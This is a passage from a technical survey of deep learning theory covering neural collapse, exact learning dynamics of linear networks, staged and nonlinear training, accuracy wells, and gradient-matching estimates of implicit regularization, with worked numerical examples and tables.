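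Square loss and cross-entropy differ most in how long a run spends near a saddle. Under the square loss, with one example per class, a singular value that starts at 0.001 reaches half its final size after about 3.5 units of time, regardless of the other singular values. Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins grow, so a singular value that falls behind the others may hardly grow at all.

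In the eight-class example, the reduced equation implies that the fifth singular value can never exceed 0.001 times the product of the first and the fourth. The fourth must therefore be at least 100 before the fifth can reach a tenth of the first. By then the smallest margin is about 230 and the loss is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Gradient flow would need more than 10⁹⁰ units of time to reach that loss, so an ordinary run would end long before then and appear to have converged to a low-rank solution.

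To see the end of this run, Garrod and colleagues divided the velocity by its size, so that the singular values kept moving at constant speed. They also factored the smallest margin out of the exponentials to prevent numerical overflow. All seven singular values became nearly equal after a path of length about 1,000. This result supports the theorem, but they had not proved that the modified flow has the same limit as the original.

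### Several layers after the free features

Several research groups also measured collapse in layers before the last. To study this, the deep unconstrained features model places L weight matrices after the free features, so L = 1 is the model above. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2023) analyses it with the square loss, weight decay and ReLUs between the matrices. The paper proves, only for two classes, that collapse is optimal at any depth if the weight decay is not too strong. Without bias terms, collapse here means that the class means are perpendicular instead of forming the simplex arrangement.

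Their runs of the model agreed with the theorem. They also trained a small version of the model to full collapse, attached its layers to an untrained ResNet-20 and trained only the ResNet. The ResNet learned the features that collapse requires. This shows that a real network can learn such features, but it does not test whether collapse is the best arrangement, because the attached layers had already collapsed and could not change.

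A year later, the same researchers, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), showed in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* that the result does not extend to many classes. By constructing a better solution, they proved that collapse in every layer is not optimal with three weight matrices and at least ten classes, or with four or more matrices and at least six classes.

For ten classes, the construction uses five items and assigns each class a different one of the ten possible pairs. In the middle layers, each class's feature vector has equal positive entries for its two items and zeros for the other three. These vectors span five dimensions, whereas collapse needs ten.

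The last hidden layer has a neuron for each pair, with weight −1 on the items in that pair and +1 on the other three. Up to scale, its pre-activation is 2 for a class that shares no items with the pair, 0 for one that shares one item, and −2 for the class with the same pair. The matrix of these pre-activations still has rank 5. The ReLU replaces −2 with 0, which raises the rank to 10, so the last weight matrix can produce ten independent outputs.

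A lower rank in the middle layers reduces the weight norm, because weight decay on many successive matrices acts almost like a penalty on the rank of their product. The reduction grows with the number of classes, K. For example, 45 classes need only ten dimensions. With four matrices, the proved bound on the ratio of the low-rank solution's loss to the collapsed solution's loss shrinks like K^(−0.1), so it halves when K grows about a thousandfold. The first part of neural collapse still holds, because all examples of a class have the same last-layer features at the optimum.

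In ten runs with four matrices, ten classes and width 30, gradient descent on its own reached a lower training loss than the collapsed solution, and the middle layers had ranks between 5 and 8. A few runs reached the same geometry as the construction. With 6 and 15 classes, training found solutions with slightly lower loss than the construction, so the construction is not always optimal, though it still proves that collapse is not optimal.

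### Why earlier runs ended in collapse

Súkeník and colleagues found that wide layers and weak weight decay made collapse more likely, even when a low-rank solution had lower loss. These settings are the usual choice in practice, so experiments could easily suggest that collapse is optimal. Earlier theorems also supported this conclusion, but they covered only two classes, two layers or linear layers. Comparing the final loss with that of a low-rank solution would have exposed the error, but this requires knowing such a solution.

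The theorem is about the minimum of a loss that includes weight decay, so it is not a result about implicit bias. Implicit bias appears in the training runs, where a wide network tends to reach a collapsed solution even though the training objective does not favour it.

To test real networks, Súkeník and colleagues added a five-layer ReLU head to a ResNet-20 and trained everything with ordinary weight decay. The third layer of the head had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, whereas neural collapse would give rank 10. They chose strong weight decay for these runs, and on CIFAR-10 weaker decay did not reduce the rank.

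### Cross-entropy, with and without weight decay

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, proved a similar result for linear layers with cross-entropy and weight decay. Here no ReLU is needed to restore the rank, because cross-entropy only requires the correct logit to be the largest, and logit matrices of rank 2 can achieve this for any number of classes. The collapsed solution is still a stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, at least when weight decay is weak. They also found that increasing the width adds more collapsed solutions than low-rank ones, which may explain why training so often finds collapse.

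Collapse remains suboptimal when weight decay is removed. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies the corresponding maximum-margin problem. To see why depth matters, suppose Z is a product of L + 1 matrices, including H, and has singular values s_i. The smallest possible total squared norm of the matrices is L + 1 times the sum of s_i^(2/(L+1)).

With one example per class, a collapsed Z with margin 1 has K − 1 singular values equal to 1. An alternative groups the classes into pairs. Each example gets a logit of 1 for its own class, −1 for the other class in its pair and 0 for the rest. This also has margin 1, but only K/2 nonzero singular values, all equal to 2. The table gives the squared norm per matrix:

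| Classes | Collapse, any L | Pairs, L = 1 | Pairs, L = 2 | Pairs, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.17 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 4.76 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 7.94 | 7.07 |

Pairs have a lower objective value than collapse from L = 3 with four classes and from L = 2 with six. The theorem gives the same thresholds and shows that collapse remains a local optimum. In the limit of infinite depth, the best solution within a symmetric family has rank 2, with the classes at the corners of a regular polygon.

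Depth also changes the path of training. From a Hadamard start, the factor a_i in the reduced equation becomes a_i^(2L/(L+1)). With L = 3, a small singular value four times as large as another grows at about twice the relative rate, so early differences widen. In deeper models, the KL divergence can increase without bound as a run approaches a low-rank solution, so the proof for L = 1 does not extend to them. Large width works against this effect, because with small random weights the first changes to the logits are close to the collapsed pattern and the singular values start out nearly equal. Garrod and colleagues list formally extending their analysis of the dynamics to random starts as an open problem.

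They tested the predictions on a ResNet-20 with a ReLU head, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With L = 1, the effective rank of the average logits was close to K − 1, as in neural collapse. It fell as the head became deeper and generally rose as it became wider. Among 45 MNIST models, those with lower effective rank tended to perform worse on test data.

Skip connections may explain why collapse is nevertheless so common. Garrod and colleagues point out that most networks in the original experiments had skip connections, and that VGG, which lacks them, showed the weakest collapse. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) supports this explanation. According to *CÆNL* (2026), it shows that the global optima of particular ResNet and transformer models with weight penalties are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to exact collapse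 as depth increases. In the models without skip connections, greater depth favours lower rank instead.

Other work drops the assumption of free features. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) considers networks with actual inputs whose classes are orthogonally separable. For shallow ReLU networks with general data, *CÆNL* cites an analysis by Hong and Ling in which collapse depends on the architecture and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. When the signal is weak, a network can collapse on its training data and still predict poorly on new data.

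## Learning in stages: from exact linear solutions to nonlinear training

Most of the predictions so far describe where training ends, but for linear networks, theory can also predict the order in which a network learns the parts of its task. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations of a two-layer linear network for the square loss and a special set of starting weights. In their solution, the loss stays flat for long stretches and then drops suddenly, as it often does in nonlinear networks. Several groups have since tested how far this resemblance goes.

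### The two-layer solution

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then minimises ½‖W₂W₁ − T‖², where T is the matrix of correlations between targets and inputs. Gradient flow gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(T − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (T − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Write T as USVᵀ, where U and V contain its singular vectors and the diagonal matrix S contains its singular values. Each singular value s measures how strongly one combination of inputs predicts one combination of outputs. Now start training at W₁ = RDVᵀ and W₂ = UDRᵀ, where R is any orthogonal matrix and D is diagonal. This start is aligned, because the singular vectors of the two layers match each other and those of T. It is also balanced, because both layers have the same D. Substituting it into the first equation gives

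dW₁/dt = RD(S − D²)Vᵀ.

The singular vectors therefore stay fixed, and each diagonal entry d of D follows dd/dt = d(s − d²). The matching singular value of the product W₂W₁ is a = d², so the chain rule gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Each singular value grows on its own, along an S-shaped curve. From a starting value a₀, it reaches half its final size at

t = log(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s).

If the target singular values are s = 3 and s = 1 and both learned values start at 0.001, the larger reaches half its final value at t = 1.33 and the smaller at t = 3.45. At t = 1.70, the larger has reached 90% of its final value, while the smaller is still 0.03. The loss falls from 5 to about 0.5, levels off, and then falls to zero.

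A smaller initialization separates the stages further. Starting from 10⁻⁶, the two singular values reach half their final size at times 2.49 and 6.91, but each rise takes as long as before. Greedy low-rank learning describes the limit of this separation for more general problems. With cross-entropy, softmax couples the singular values, so they no longer follow independent curves.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks trained on 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. Linear networks with small random weights, which are neither exactly aligned nor exactly balanced, followed the predicted curves reasonably well, as did a network with tanh activations. For the tanh network, they measured how strongly outputs correlated with inputs along each pair of singular vectors of T. This quantity shows when the network learns each relationship but does not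 capture any mixing between them.

The test was also undemanding, because a linear map can fit any targets on 32 orthogonal inputs without a nonlinear activation. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small weights starts out nearly linear. ReLU has a kink at zero that remains however small the weights are. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depended on the task and did not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network entered its nonlinear range.

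### How depth changes the growth rate

For N weight matrices with an aligned and balanced start, the equation becomes

da/dt = N a^(2−2/N) (s − a).

Arora and colleagues proved that the factor N a^(2−2/N) does not depend on alignment. From any balanced start, and for any analytic loss, each singular value of the product grows at a rate equal to that factor times the downward slope of the loss along its singular direction. Without alignment, the singular vectors can rotate, so the equations no longer separate, but a singular value's size still affects its growth in the same way.

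The exponent 2 − 2/N is 1 for two matrices and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as depth increases. With two matrices, singular values under equal pull from the data grow by the same percentage. With three or more, the larger one grows by a greater percentage. Integrating the equation for the same two singular values gives these half-height times:

| Weight matrices | Starting value | s = 3 | s = 1 |
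|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.49 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3.14 | 9.15 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 33.1 | 99.2 |

Arora and colleagues also worked out how one singular value limits another when both help fit a single measurement. Suppose the singular vectors are fixed, both values start at 0.001, and the measurement pulls the first twice as hard as the second. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.50 with one matrix, 0.032 with two and 0.006 with three. With three matrices, the second can never exceed 0.008, however large the first grows. This explains how a deeper product can end closer to low rank without any penalty on rank.

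### How much a linear classifier explains

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for stages of learning in ordinary ReLU classifiers trained with cross-entropy and no explicit regularisation. They asked how much of a network's early performance a linear classifier could explain.

Their measure uses mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. I(F; Y) is the information F gives about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the information F still adds once L is known. The first minus the second is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. Dividing this difference by I(F; Y) gives a share, which is 1 if F adds nothing to L.

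Two accurate classifiers agree on many examples even if they have nothing else in common. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a random classifier that was as informative about the labels as the linear one. The table shows the shares on test data when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance.

| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
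|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic sinusoid | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The comparison shows that shared accuracy is not the whole explanation. The evidence is weakest for MNIST, where a random classifier already explains about half of the performance. The largest gap, for distinguishing the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, should be discounted somewhat. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task, so Nakkiran and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the network's predictions, which gave it an advantage over the random classifier.

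A network with a high share can still compute a nonlinear function. In one of their small examples, a linear classifier explained the network's predictions well, but the network's decision boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the training data.

As training continued, the part explained by the linear classifier levelled off but did not shrink, so the network added to what it had learned without losing it. A further experiment compared an 18-layer ResNet with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The smaller networks explained shares of 0.68 to 0.72, while equally accurate random classifiers explained 0.20 to 0.40. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

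These stages differ from those in Saxe's solution. A linear network learns the directions of a linear map one after another, but its function is linear at every stage. The ResNet moved from roughly linear predictions to ones that only deeper networks could match. The linear theory can explain at most the first of the ResNet's stages, and Nakkiran and colleagues left open why early learning is roughly linear.

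### When a ReLU network follows a linear one

For two-layer networks without bias terms, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, gave one set of conditions under which the match is exact. Their starting point is the identity

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

Such a network therefore always computes a linear function plus an even function, meaning one with the same value at x and −x. Suppose the dataset contains −x for every input x, with the opposite target. Then the even part cannot help fit the targets.

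The theorem also restricts the starting weights. Every neuron's input weights must equal its output weight v times a common unit vector r. The |z| part of that neuron then contributes v|v||r·x|/2 to the output. If the positive and negative output weights have equal norms, these contributions cancel throughout training. The ReLU network, with weights √2 times as large, then computes the same function as a linear network that learns at half the speed. In the example with s = 3, it would reach half-height at time 2.67 instead of 1.33.

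The result holds for both the square loss and the logistic loss, so with the logistic loss and linearly separable data, the network converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier. This is a much stronger guarantee than convergence to a KKT point, which is what theory provides for ReLU networks in general. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result comes from the network's linear behaviour rather than any special property of the activation function.

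The experiments tested the theorem from small random weights, which do not satisfy its starting condition. After time and weight size were rescaled, the weights of the ReLU and linear networks differed by less than 0.3%. Comparing loss curves alone could not have ruled out that the networks were learning different functions that happened to improve at the same rate.

The match is also a limitation, because the target was nonlinear and the network could only reach the best linear fit, so the loss in these runs settled above zero. An earlier margin proof for leaky-ReLU networks relied on adding a mirrored copy of each example to the data. Zhang and colleagues say this can make a network fail on a task it might otherwise have learned.

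The symmetry condition excludes most real datasets. For example, raw images have no negative pixel values, so a dataset of them never contains both x and −x. The theorem therefore cannot by itself explain the early linear learning on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues suggested adding bias terms as one way to study nonlinear behaviour. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) reports experiments in which bias terms instead made ReLU networks learn more like linear ones, at least early in training. On nonlinear problems, the similarity was temporary. The effect also appeared in image classification, although the symmetry theorem does not predict it there.

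The equivalence fails for deeper networks, even on symmetric data. A ReLU network with three layers and no bias terms can compute nonlinear functions that satisfy f(−x) = −f(x), and deep networks learned such functions in the experiments. When the target was linear, the deep ReLU networks learned a linear map, but their middle layers had rank 2, compared with rank 1 in a linear network.

A ReLU network can also learn like several linear networks at once. On the two orthogonal inputs that Boursier and colleagues had used, its loss dropped at the same times and by the same amounts as the losses of two linear networks, each trained on one input. On an XOR-like task with four points, which no linear classifier can solve, its loss curve matched those of four linear networks. Zhang and colleagues derived why the groups of neurons do not interfere with each other for orthogonal inputs, but for XOR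 the only evidence is the matching loss curves.

### One neuron at a time

With many orthogonal inputs, the ReLU network in that analysis behaves like two linear networks, one for positive targets and one for negative targets. This requires neurons that are active on every example whose target has a given sign, and networks of ordinary width rarely contain such neurons. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* proves results for networks without them.

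The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow on the square loss. The inputs must be orthogonal and have length 1, and each neuron's output weight must start with the same magnitude as its input weight vector. As the scale α of the initial weights shrinks, with time measured in units of log(1/α), the training path becomes a sequence of jumps. Between jumps, the network stays at a saddle of the loss. At each jump, one neuron grows from almost zero to its final size and fits all the remaining examples on which it is active.

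While a neuron is tiny, its size grows exponentially. The rate is

(1/n) √(Σ y_i²),

where n is the number of training examples. The sum runs over the unfitted examples on which the neuron is active and whose targets have the same sign as its output weight. The neuron jumps when its size has grown from α to about 1.

For example, suppose there are four inputs, all with target 1, and two neurons with positive output weights. Neuron A is active on examples 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B on examples 3 and 4. Neuron A's growth rate is √3/4 ≈ 0.43 and neuron B's is √2/4 ≈ 0.35, so neuron A jumps first, at time 4/√3 ≈ 2.31, and fits its three examples. This leaves only example 4 for neuron B, so its rate falls to 0.25 and it jumps at time 3.04.

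In the linear solution, the data alone determine which relationship grows fastest. In a nonlinear network, the random starting weights also matter because they determine which inputs activate each neuron. Two runs on the same data can therefore learn the examples in different groups and at different times.

The sequence of jumps also determines the final norm. The two neurons in the example end with a total squared norm of 5.46, compared with 4 for a single neuron that fits all four training examples. The paper proves that, in general, the squared norm ends within a constant factor of the smallest possible value, which answers a question that Dana and colleagues had left open.

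In the accompanying experiment, six neurons learned 64 orthogonal examples. The loss dropped at the times an algorithm had calculated using only the starting weights and the data. Matching these times is a stricter test than observing a staircase in the loss, which many theories could explain. The result is limited to orthogonal inputs and the square loss, and cross-entropy would need a separate analysis.

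### Accuracy that rises, falls and recovers

Some stages of learning can be invisible in the loss curve. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) tracked accuracy, the share of examples a network classifies correctly. When training started from small weights, accuracy often rose quickly, fell sharply and recovered only much later. The rise and most of the fall happened while the loss hardly changed.

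The theory covers linear networks with random starting weights, and inputs whose correlations have a simple symmetric form. It uses the square loss because cross-entropy is harder to analyse. With two layers and tiny weights, each singular direction of T, with singular value s, enters the average product W₂W₁ in proportion to sinh(2st) at training time t. At very early times this is almost proportional to s, so the product is a tiny copy of T and classifies examples as T would. Later, the directions with the largest s dominate. For s = 3 and s = 1, the ratio of their contributions starts at 3 and reaches 56 by t = 1.

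At that point the network classifies examples as if T consisted only of its largest singular component. If this component is a worse classifier than T, accuracy falls, but the loss barely changes because the whole product is still close to zero. Accuracy recovers once the weaker directions grow, a process Saxe's equation describes.

The most extreme case assigns each of p inputs to one of p classes at random. The singular values of T are then the square roots of the number of inputs in each class, so larger classes grow faster. For inputs in smaller classes, the correct score becomes tiny compared with random fluctuations that the larger classes amplify. Gusev and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches 100%, then 0%, then 100% again, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero first and p and the width then grow together. Accuracy recovers only if the width exceeds about 63% of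 p, because about that share of the classes receive at least one input.

The theory also predicts when there should be no well. If every class has exactly one input, all the singular values are equal, and the accuracy of a two-layer network never falls. The accuracy of a one-layer model also never falls if T classifies every training example correctly.

For three or more layers, the theorem assumes that T has a single largest singular value. Under this assumption, the rise and the later switch to the leading component occur with probability approaching 1 for three layers and at least one half for four or more. Recovery from a random start remains unproved. Gusev and colleagues proved it only for aligned and balanced starting weights, using the equation with exponent 2 − 2/N.

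In experiments beyond these assumptions, accuracy wells appeared with cross-entropy loss in ReLU networks trained on MNIST and in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the wells appeared with five random seeds and also with momentum and Adam, though the drop was smaller with Adam. On CIFAR-10, training and test accuracy fell together, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Larger starting weights made accuracy rise more steadily. When linear networks were trained on MNIST from small weights, the two- and three-layer networks had a well but the one-layer network did not, so small starting weights alone are not enough to produce one.

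The cause in nonlinear networks is less certain. Near the bottom of the well, fewer neurons contributed to the scores of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and the network predicted fewer classes. Both observations fit the idea that a few components dominate. But a network that predicts only two of ten equally common digits cannot exceed 20% accuracy, so the smaller number of predicted classes is partly another description of the drop in accuracy.

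The theory does not yet explain every well, even in linear networks. In one experiment, three-layer networks developed a well when each class had exactly one input, although all the singular values were equal. Gusev and colleagues list this case as an open problem, along with the mechanism in nonlinear networks.

### Average-case prediction or proof

Researchers disagree about what such experiments need to establish. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, with solvable cases such as deep linear networks used as physicists use the harmonic oscillator. They prioritize accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and want clear experiments to confirm every major development. They expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange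 for a simple account of the cases that matter. They still want a mathematical theory, with assumptions about weights and training that eventually follow from first principles.

Nam and colleagues argued in 2025 for first solving layerwise linear models, which are linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are fixed. Linear networks are one example. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) illustrate the benefit of this approach in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, which calculates exactly how one gradient step changes the features in every layer of a very wide linear network. Each layer's feature similarities acquire a rank-one component aligned with the targets, and this component is stronger in later layers. Earlier work had found a comparable change in nonlinear networks, but only with one hidden layer. Dropping the activation function let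 Bhandarkar and Hanin treat deeper networks, but it left the prediction untested for deep nonlinear networks.

An unproved step can make a prediction about typical behaviour wrong, as Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) show in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*. Bordelon and Pehlevan had predicted that, during long training, the loss falls as the same power of time at every depth. Watanabe and colleagues object that this analysis used a relation derived for two layers without establishing that it holds for more.

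In their own analysis, depth does help on difficult tasks, where much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs vary little. They measure difficulty with a number p and count tasks with p below 1 as difficult. For p = ½, their equations imply that the loss falls like t^(−0.67) with two layers and t^(−0.75) with three. Reducing the loss tenfold then means training for about 32 times as many steps with two layers and 22 times as many with three. On easy tasks, the exponent does not depend on depth. Experiments with ReLU networks showed a similar pattern. Watanabe and colleagues caution that the two analyses are not directly comparable because their settings differ, so theirs does not strictly refute the earlier one.

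The nuclear-norm conjecture gives some support to each side of the dispute. Its 4 × 4 counterexample is the kind of handcrafted case that Simon and colleagues are willing to give up. But the conjecture's predictions had also been poor on random matrices with few known entries. Those average-case tests were enough to cast doubt on the conjecture, though only the counterexample refuted it.

The proof in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* follows a heuristic picture that the paper credits to Kunin and colleagues, in which a dormant neuron becomes active during each plateau. The paper says this intuition falls short of a complete and rigorous account. The proof adds the jump times and the bound on the final norm for orthogonal inputs.

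## Measuring the bias where no formula is known

Theorems about linear networks often predict a property of a single weight vector, such as its distance from the least-norm fit. A ReLU network has no such vector, so testing the prediction there means measuring something else.

Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network* (2023), ran into this problem. They studied linear networks of L layers in which every weight matrix before the last layer is a column times a row. If the layers start balanced and gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, that fit minimises

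‖θ‖^Ω / Ω − θ·θ₀ / ‖θ₀‖^(2−Ω), where Ω = 2L/(2L−1),

among all perfect fits. Here θ is the vector of coefficients that the network computes and θ₀ is its starting value. As θ₀ shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes and the rule becomes least l2 norm. SGD adds another term, which they argue partly cancels the effect of θ₀. SGD should therefore end closer to the least-norm fit than full-batch gradient descent from the same start.

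They tested this on 40 examples with 100 Gaussian input coordinates, 20 of which determined the target. For linear networks, they could compute the distance between the trained θ and the least-norm fit. SGD ended closer to that fit at every starting scale they tried, in three-layer rank-1 networks and in ordinary four-layer linear networks.

They then trained a four-layer ReLU network on the same data. Because this network has no θ, they reported its test error instead, which was lower with SGD. In their introduction, they count this as empirical verification on nonlinear networks, although they later acknowledge that their theory does not extend to such networks.

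### What test error measures

Even for a linear model, the theory predicts the weights, not the test error, and different weights can have the same test error. If the input coordinates are independent with variance 1 and the targets have no noise, the expected squared error of a weight vector is its squared distance from the true weights. In the earlier example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, if the true weights are (0, 2.5), the least-norm fit (1, 2) and the fit (−1, 3) both have test error 1.25, although they are √5 apart.

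In Lyu and Zhu's data, the least-norm fit is a poor predictor. With 40 examples in 100 dimensions, its expected test error is 60% of the error of a model that always outputs zero. A network could do better by moving from the least-norm fit towards the true weights.

Other effects could also have lowered the test error of SGD in the ReLU runs:

- The target was linear, so anything that made the network's function more nearly linear would help, whatever happened to the norm.
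- Steps on four examples at a time may switch different neurons on and off than full-batch steps do.
- SGD may favour minima where the loss curves less. Lyu and Zhu mention this line of research but do not analyse it.
- After the same number of steps, the two methods may have fitted the training data to different degrees.

A closer substitute would have been to fit a linear function to the ReLU network's outputs on new inputs and measure how far that function's coefficients were from those of the least-norm fit.

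The architecture also affects test error, so a low test error is weak evidence of any implicit bias in the training method. The architecture alone cannot explain a difference between two methods on the same network, but it can explain why both do well, as the volume hypothesis suggests. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) separates the two influences by comparing SGD with randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. If making the network wider or deeper changes both test errors in the same way, the paper attributes the change to the architecture. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites earlier results that support the volume hypothesis for noiseless data.

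### Fitting a penalty to the gradients

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose estimating the bias directly from a trained network. Their method, gradient matching, has three steps:

1. Assume that the trained weights θ minimise L(θ) + R(θ), where L is the training loss and R is an unknown penalty from a chosen family.
2. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so ∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ). This gives one equation for each weight.
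3. Compute the loss gradient at the trained weights, and choose the coefficients of R that make the mean squared mismatch in these equations as small as possible.

If R is a weighted sum of candidate penalties, the last step is ordinary linear regression with the network's weights as the data points.

In ridge regression, which adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss ½‖y − Xθ‖², the method recovers λ exactly. The solution is θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the matching condition is Xᵀ(y − Xθ) = λθ. For the input (1, 2) with target 5 and λ = 5, the solution is (0.5, 1). Its output is 2.5, so the loss gradient is (−2.5, −5). The penalty's gradient is λ(0.5, 1). The two gradients sum to zero, which gives λ = 5 in both coordinates.

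To measure the quality of the fit, Rudoler and colleagues use

R² = 1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖² / ‖∇L‖².

This R² is uncentred: it compares the fitted penalty with no penalty, whereas the usual R² compares a model with the average of the data. For example, suppose someone fits an l1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), to the ridge solution (0.5, 1). The penalty's gradient there is (λ, λ), and the best λ is 3.75. The uncentred R² is 0.9, while the usual R² would be 0.

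The l1 penalty therefore seems to fit well, although it is the wrong one. Retraining shows this, because minimising the loss plus this penalty gives (0, 1.56) instead of (0.5, 1). Rudoler and colleagues recommend checking implicit effects the same way, by removing the training feature under study, adding the fitted penalty, and seeing whether retraining recovers the original weights.

### Known penalties and early stopping

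They first tried to recover penalties they had added to the loss themselves. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 200 neurons on a regression task, using 36 combinations of l1 and l2 strength and ten datasets for each. The plain l1 penalty, which has a kink at zero, did not work, so they replaced it with a quadratic for weights smaller than 0.001. The estimates were then accurate for intermediate strengths, but very weak penalties left too little signal, and very strong ones made the two candidate penalties hard to tell apart.

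The second failure is an example of collinearity. Strong penalties push most weights below 0.001, where the smoothed l1 penalty is a multiple of the squared weight. The two candidates then have almost parallel gradients, and many combinations of coefficients fit equally well. Rudoler and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows as the gradients get closer to parallel. More weights help only if they add different information, just as more measurements did not help distinguish low nuclear norm from low rank when both selected the same matrix.

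Early stopping can be used to test gradient matching because its effect is known exactly, even though it does not appear in the loss. In the ridge example, the solution (0.5, 1) is also the point that gradient descent reached after one step in the first section. For a run that stopped there, gradient matching would therefore give a ridge penalty of 5. It would give 1.67 after two steps and 0.71 after three.

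With more inputs, the equivalent penalty is θᵀΛθ for a matrix Λ that depends on the data and the stopping time. Let s be an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where n is the number of examples, η the step size and t the number of steps. The corresponding eigenvalue of Λ is

s / ((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1),

which goes to zero as training continues. Rudoler and colleagues checked this formula, due to Ali and colleagues, on regressions with 1,000 examples and ten weights. A symmetric 10 × 10 matrix has 55 unknown entries, but one run gives only ten equations. They therefore trained on ten datasets with the same inputs and different targets, stopped each run after 500 steps, and recovered the whole matrix.

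They also fitted a diagonal matrix to a single run. It differed from the true Λ, yet retraining with it reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly. This is expected, because ten coefficients can satisfy ten equations whenever no weight is zero. Successful retraining therefore does not identify the penalty. Two penalties with the same gradient at the trained weights will both reproduce those weights, provided that the weights are the unique minimum under both.

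Resampling one dataset is an easier way to obtain more equations, but it worked less well. With 100 resampled runs, the estimated matrix was closer than a matrix of zeros to the true matrix only when the noise in the targets had a standard deviation above about 6. The main experiment used a standard deviation of 1.

### Dropout in deep networks

Dropout randomly sets hidden neurons to zero during training. In the theory of linear models, it acts as an l2 penalty that adapts to the data. To test how far this holds for nonlinear networks, Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 ReLU classifiers on MNIST, with eight dropout rates, two depths, three widths and ten random seeds. They then fitted a single ridge coefficient to each network's loss gradient, computed with dropout switched off.

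In narrow networks the coefficient rose sharply at high dropout rates, while in wide networks it was generally smaller and flat or falling. The R² values were low, so the ridge penalty explained little of the gradient.

For ten networks with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a dropout rate of 0.3, they ran the retraining test from the same starting weights:

| Training | Median test accuracy |
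|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| No dropout, fitted ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The fitted penalty did not reproduce the benefit of dropout for any of the ten seeds. Its coefficients were between about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. At the learning rate and momentum of these runs, a penalty this small would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% over 12,000 passes through the data, so the last two rows could hardly have differed. The coefficients were this small because the networks had fitted their training data almost perfectly, which left very little loss gradient for the penalty to match.

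All the fitted coefficients were positive, but this does not show that dropout had an effect. In a homogeneous network that classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the cross-entropy loss, so the ridge coefficient is positive with or without dropout. Rudoler and colleagues used networks without dropout as controls, and caution that a nonzero coefficient can also reflect unfinished optimisation.

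### When there is nothing to match, or no penalty to find

At a perfect fit under the square loss, the loss gradient is zero, so gradient matching returns a ridge coefficient of zero and R² is undefined. The result is the same for (1, 2), where the plain two-weight model ends, and for (0.016, 2.492), where the difference-of-squares model ends, so the method cannot detect the bias that separates these two fits. At a least-norm fit, the penalty's gradient is a nonzero combination of the gradients of the training outputs. Testing that condition would require a free coefficient for every training example.

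Rudoler and colleagues also describe a version of the method that follows the whole training path and compares each step with the loss gradient. For full-batch gradient descent the difference is zero by construction, so to study the effect of finite steps they compared each step with an accurate simulation of gradient flow. This let them estimate a known penalty on large gradients, with a strength proportional to the step size. They used tanh networks because the calculation needs second derivatives. They present the comparison as a calibration of the method, not as proof that this penalty explains test accuracy.

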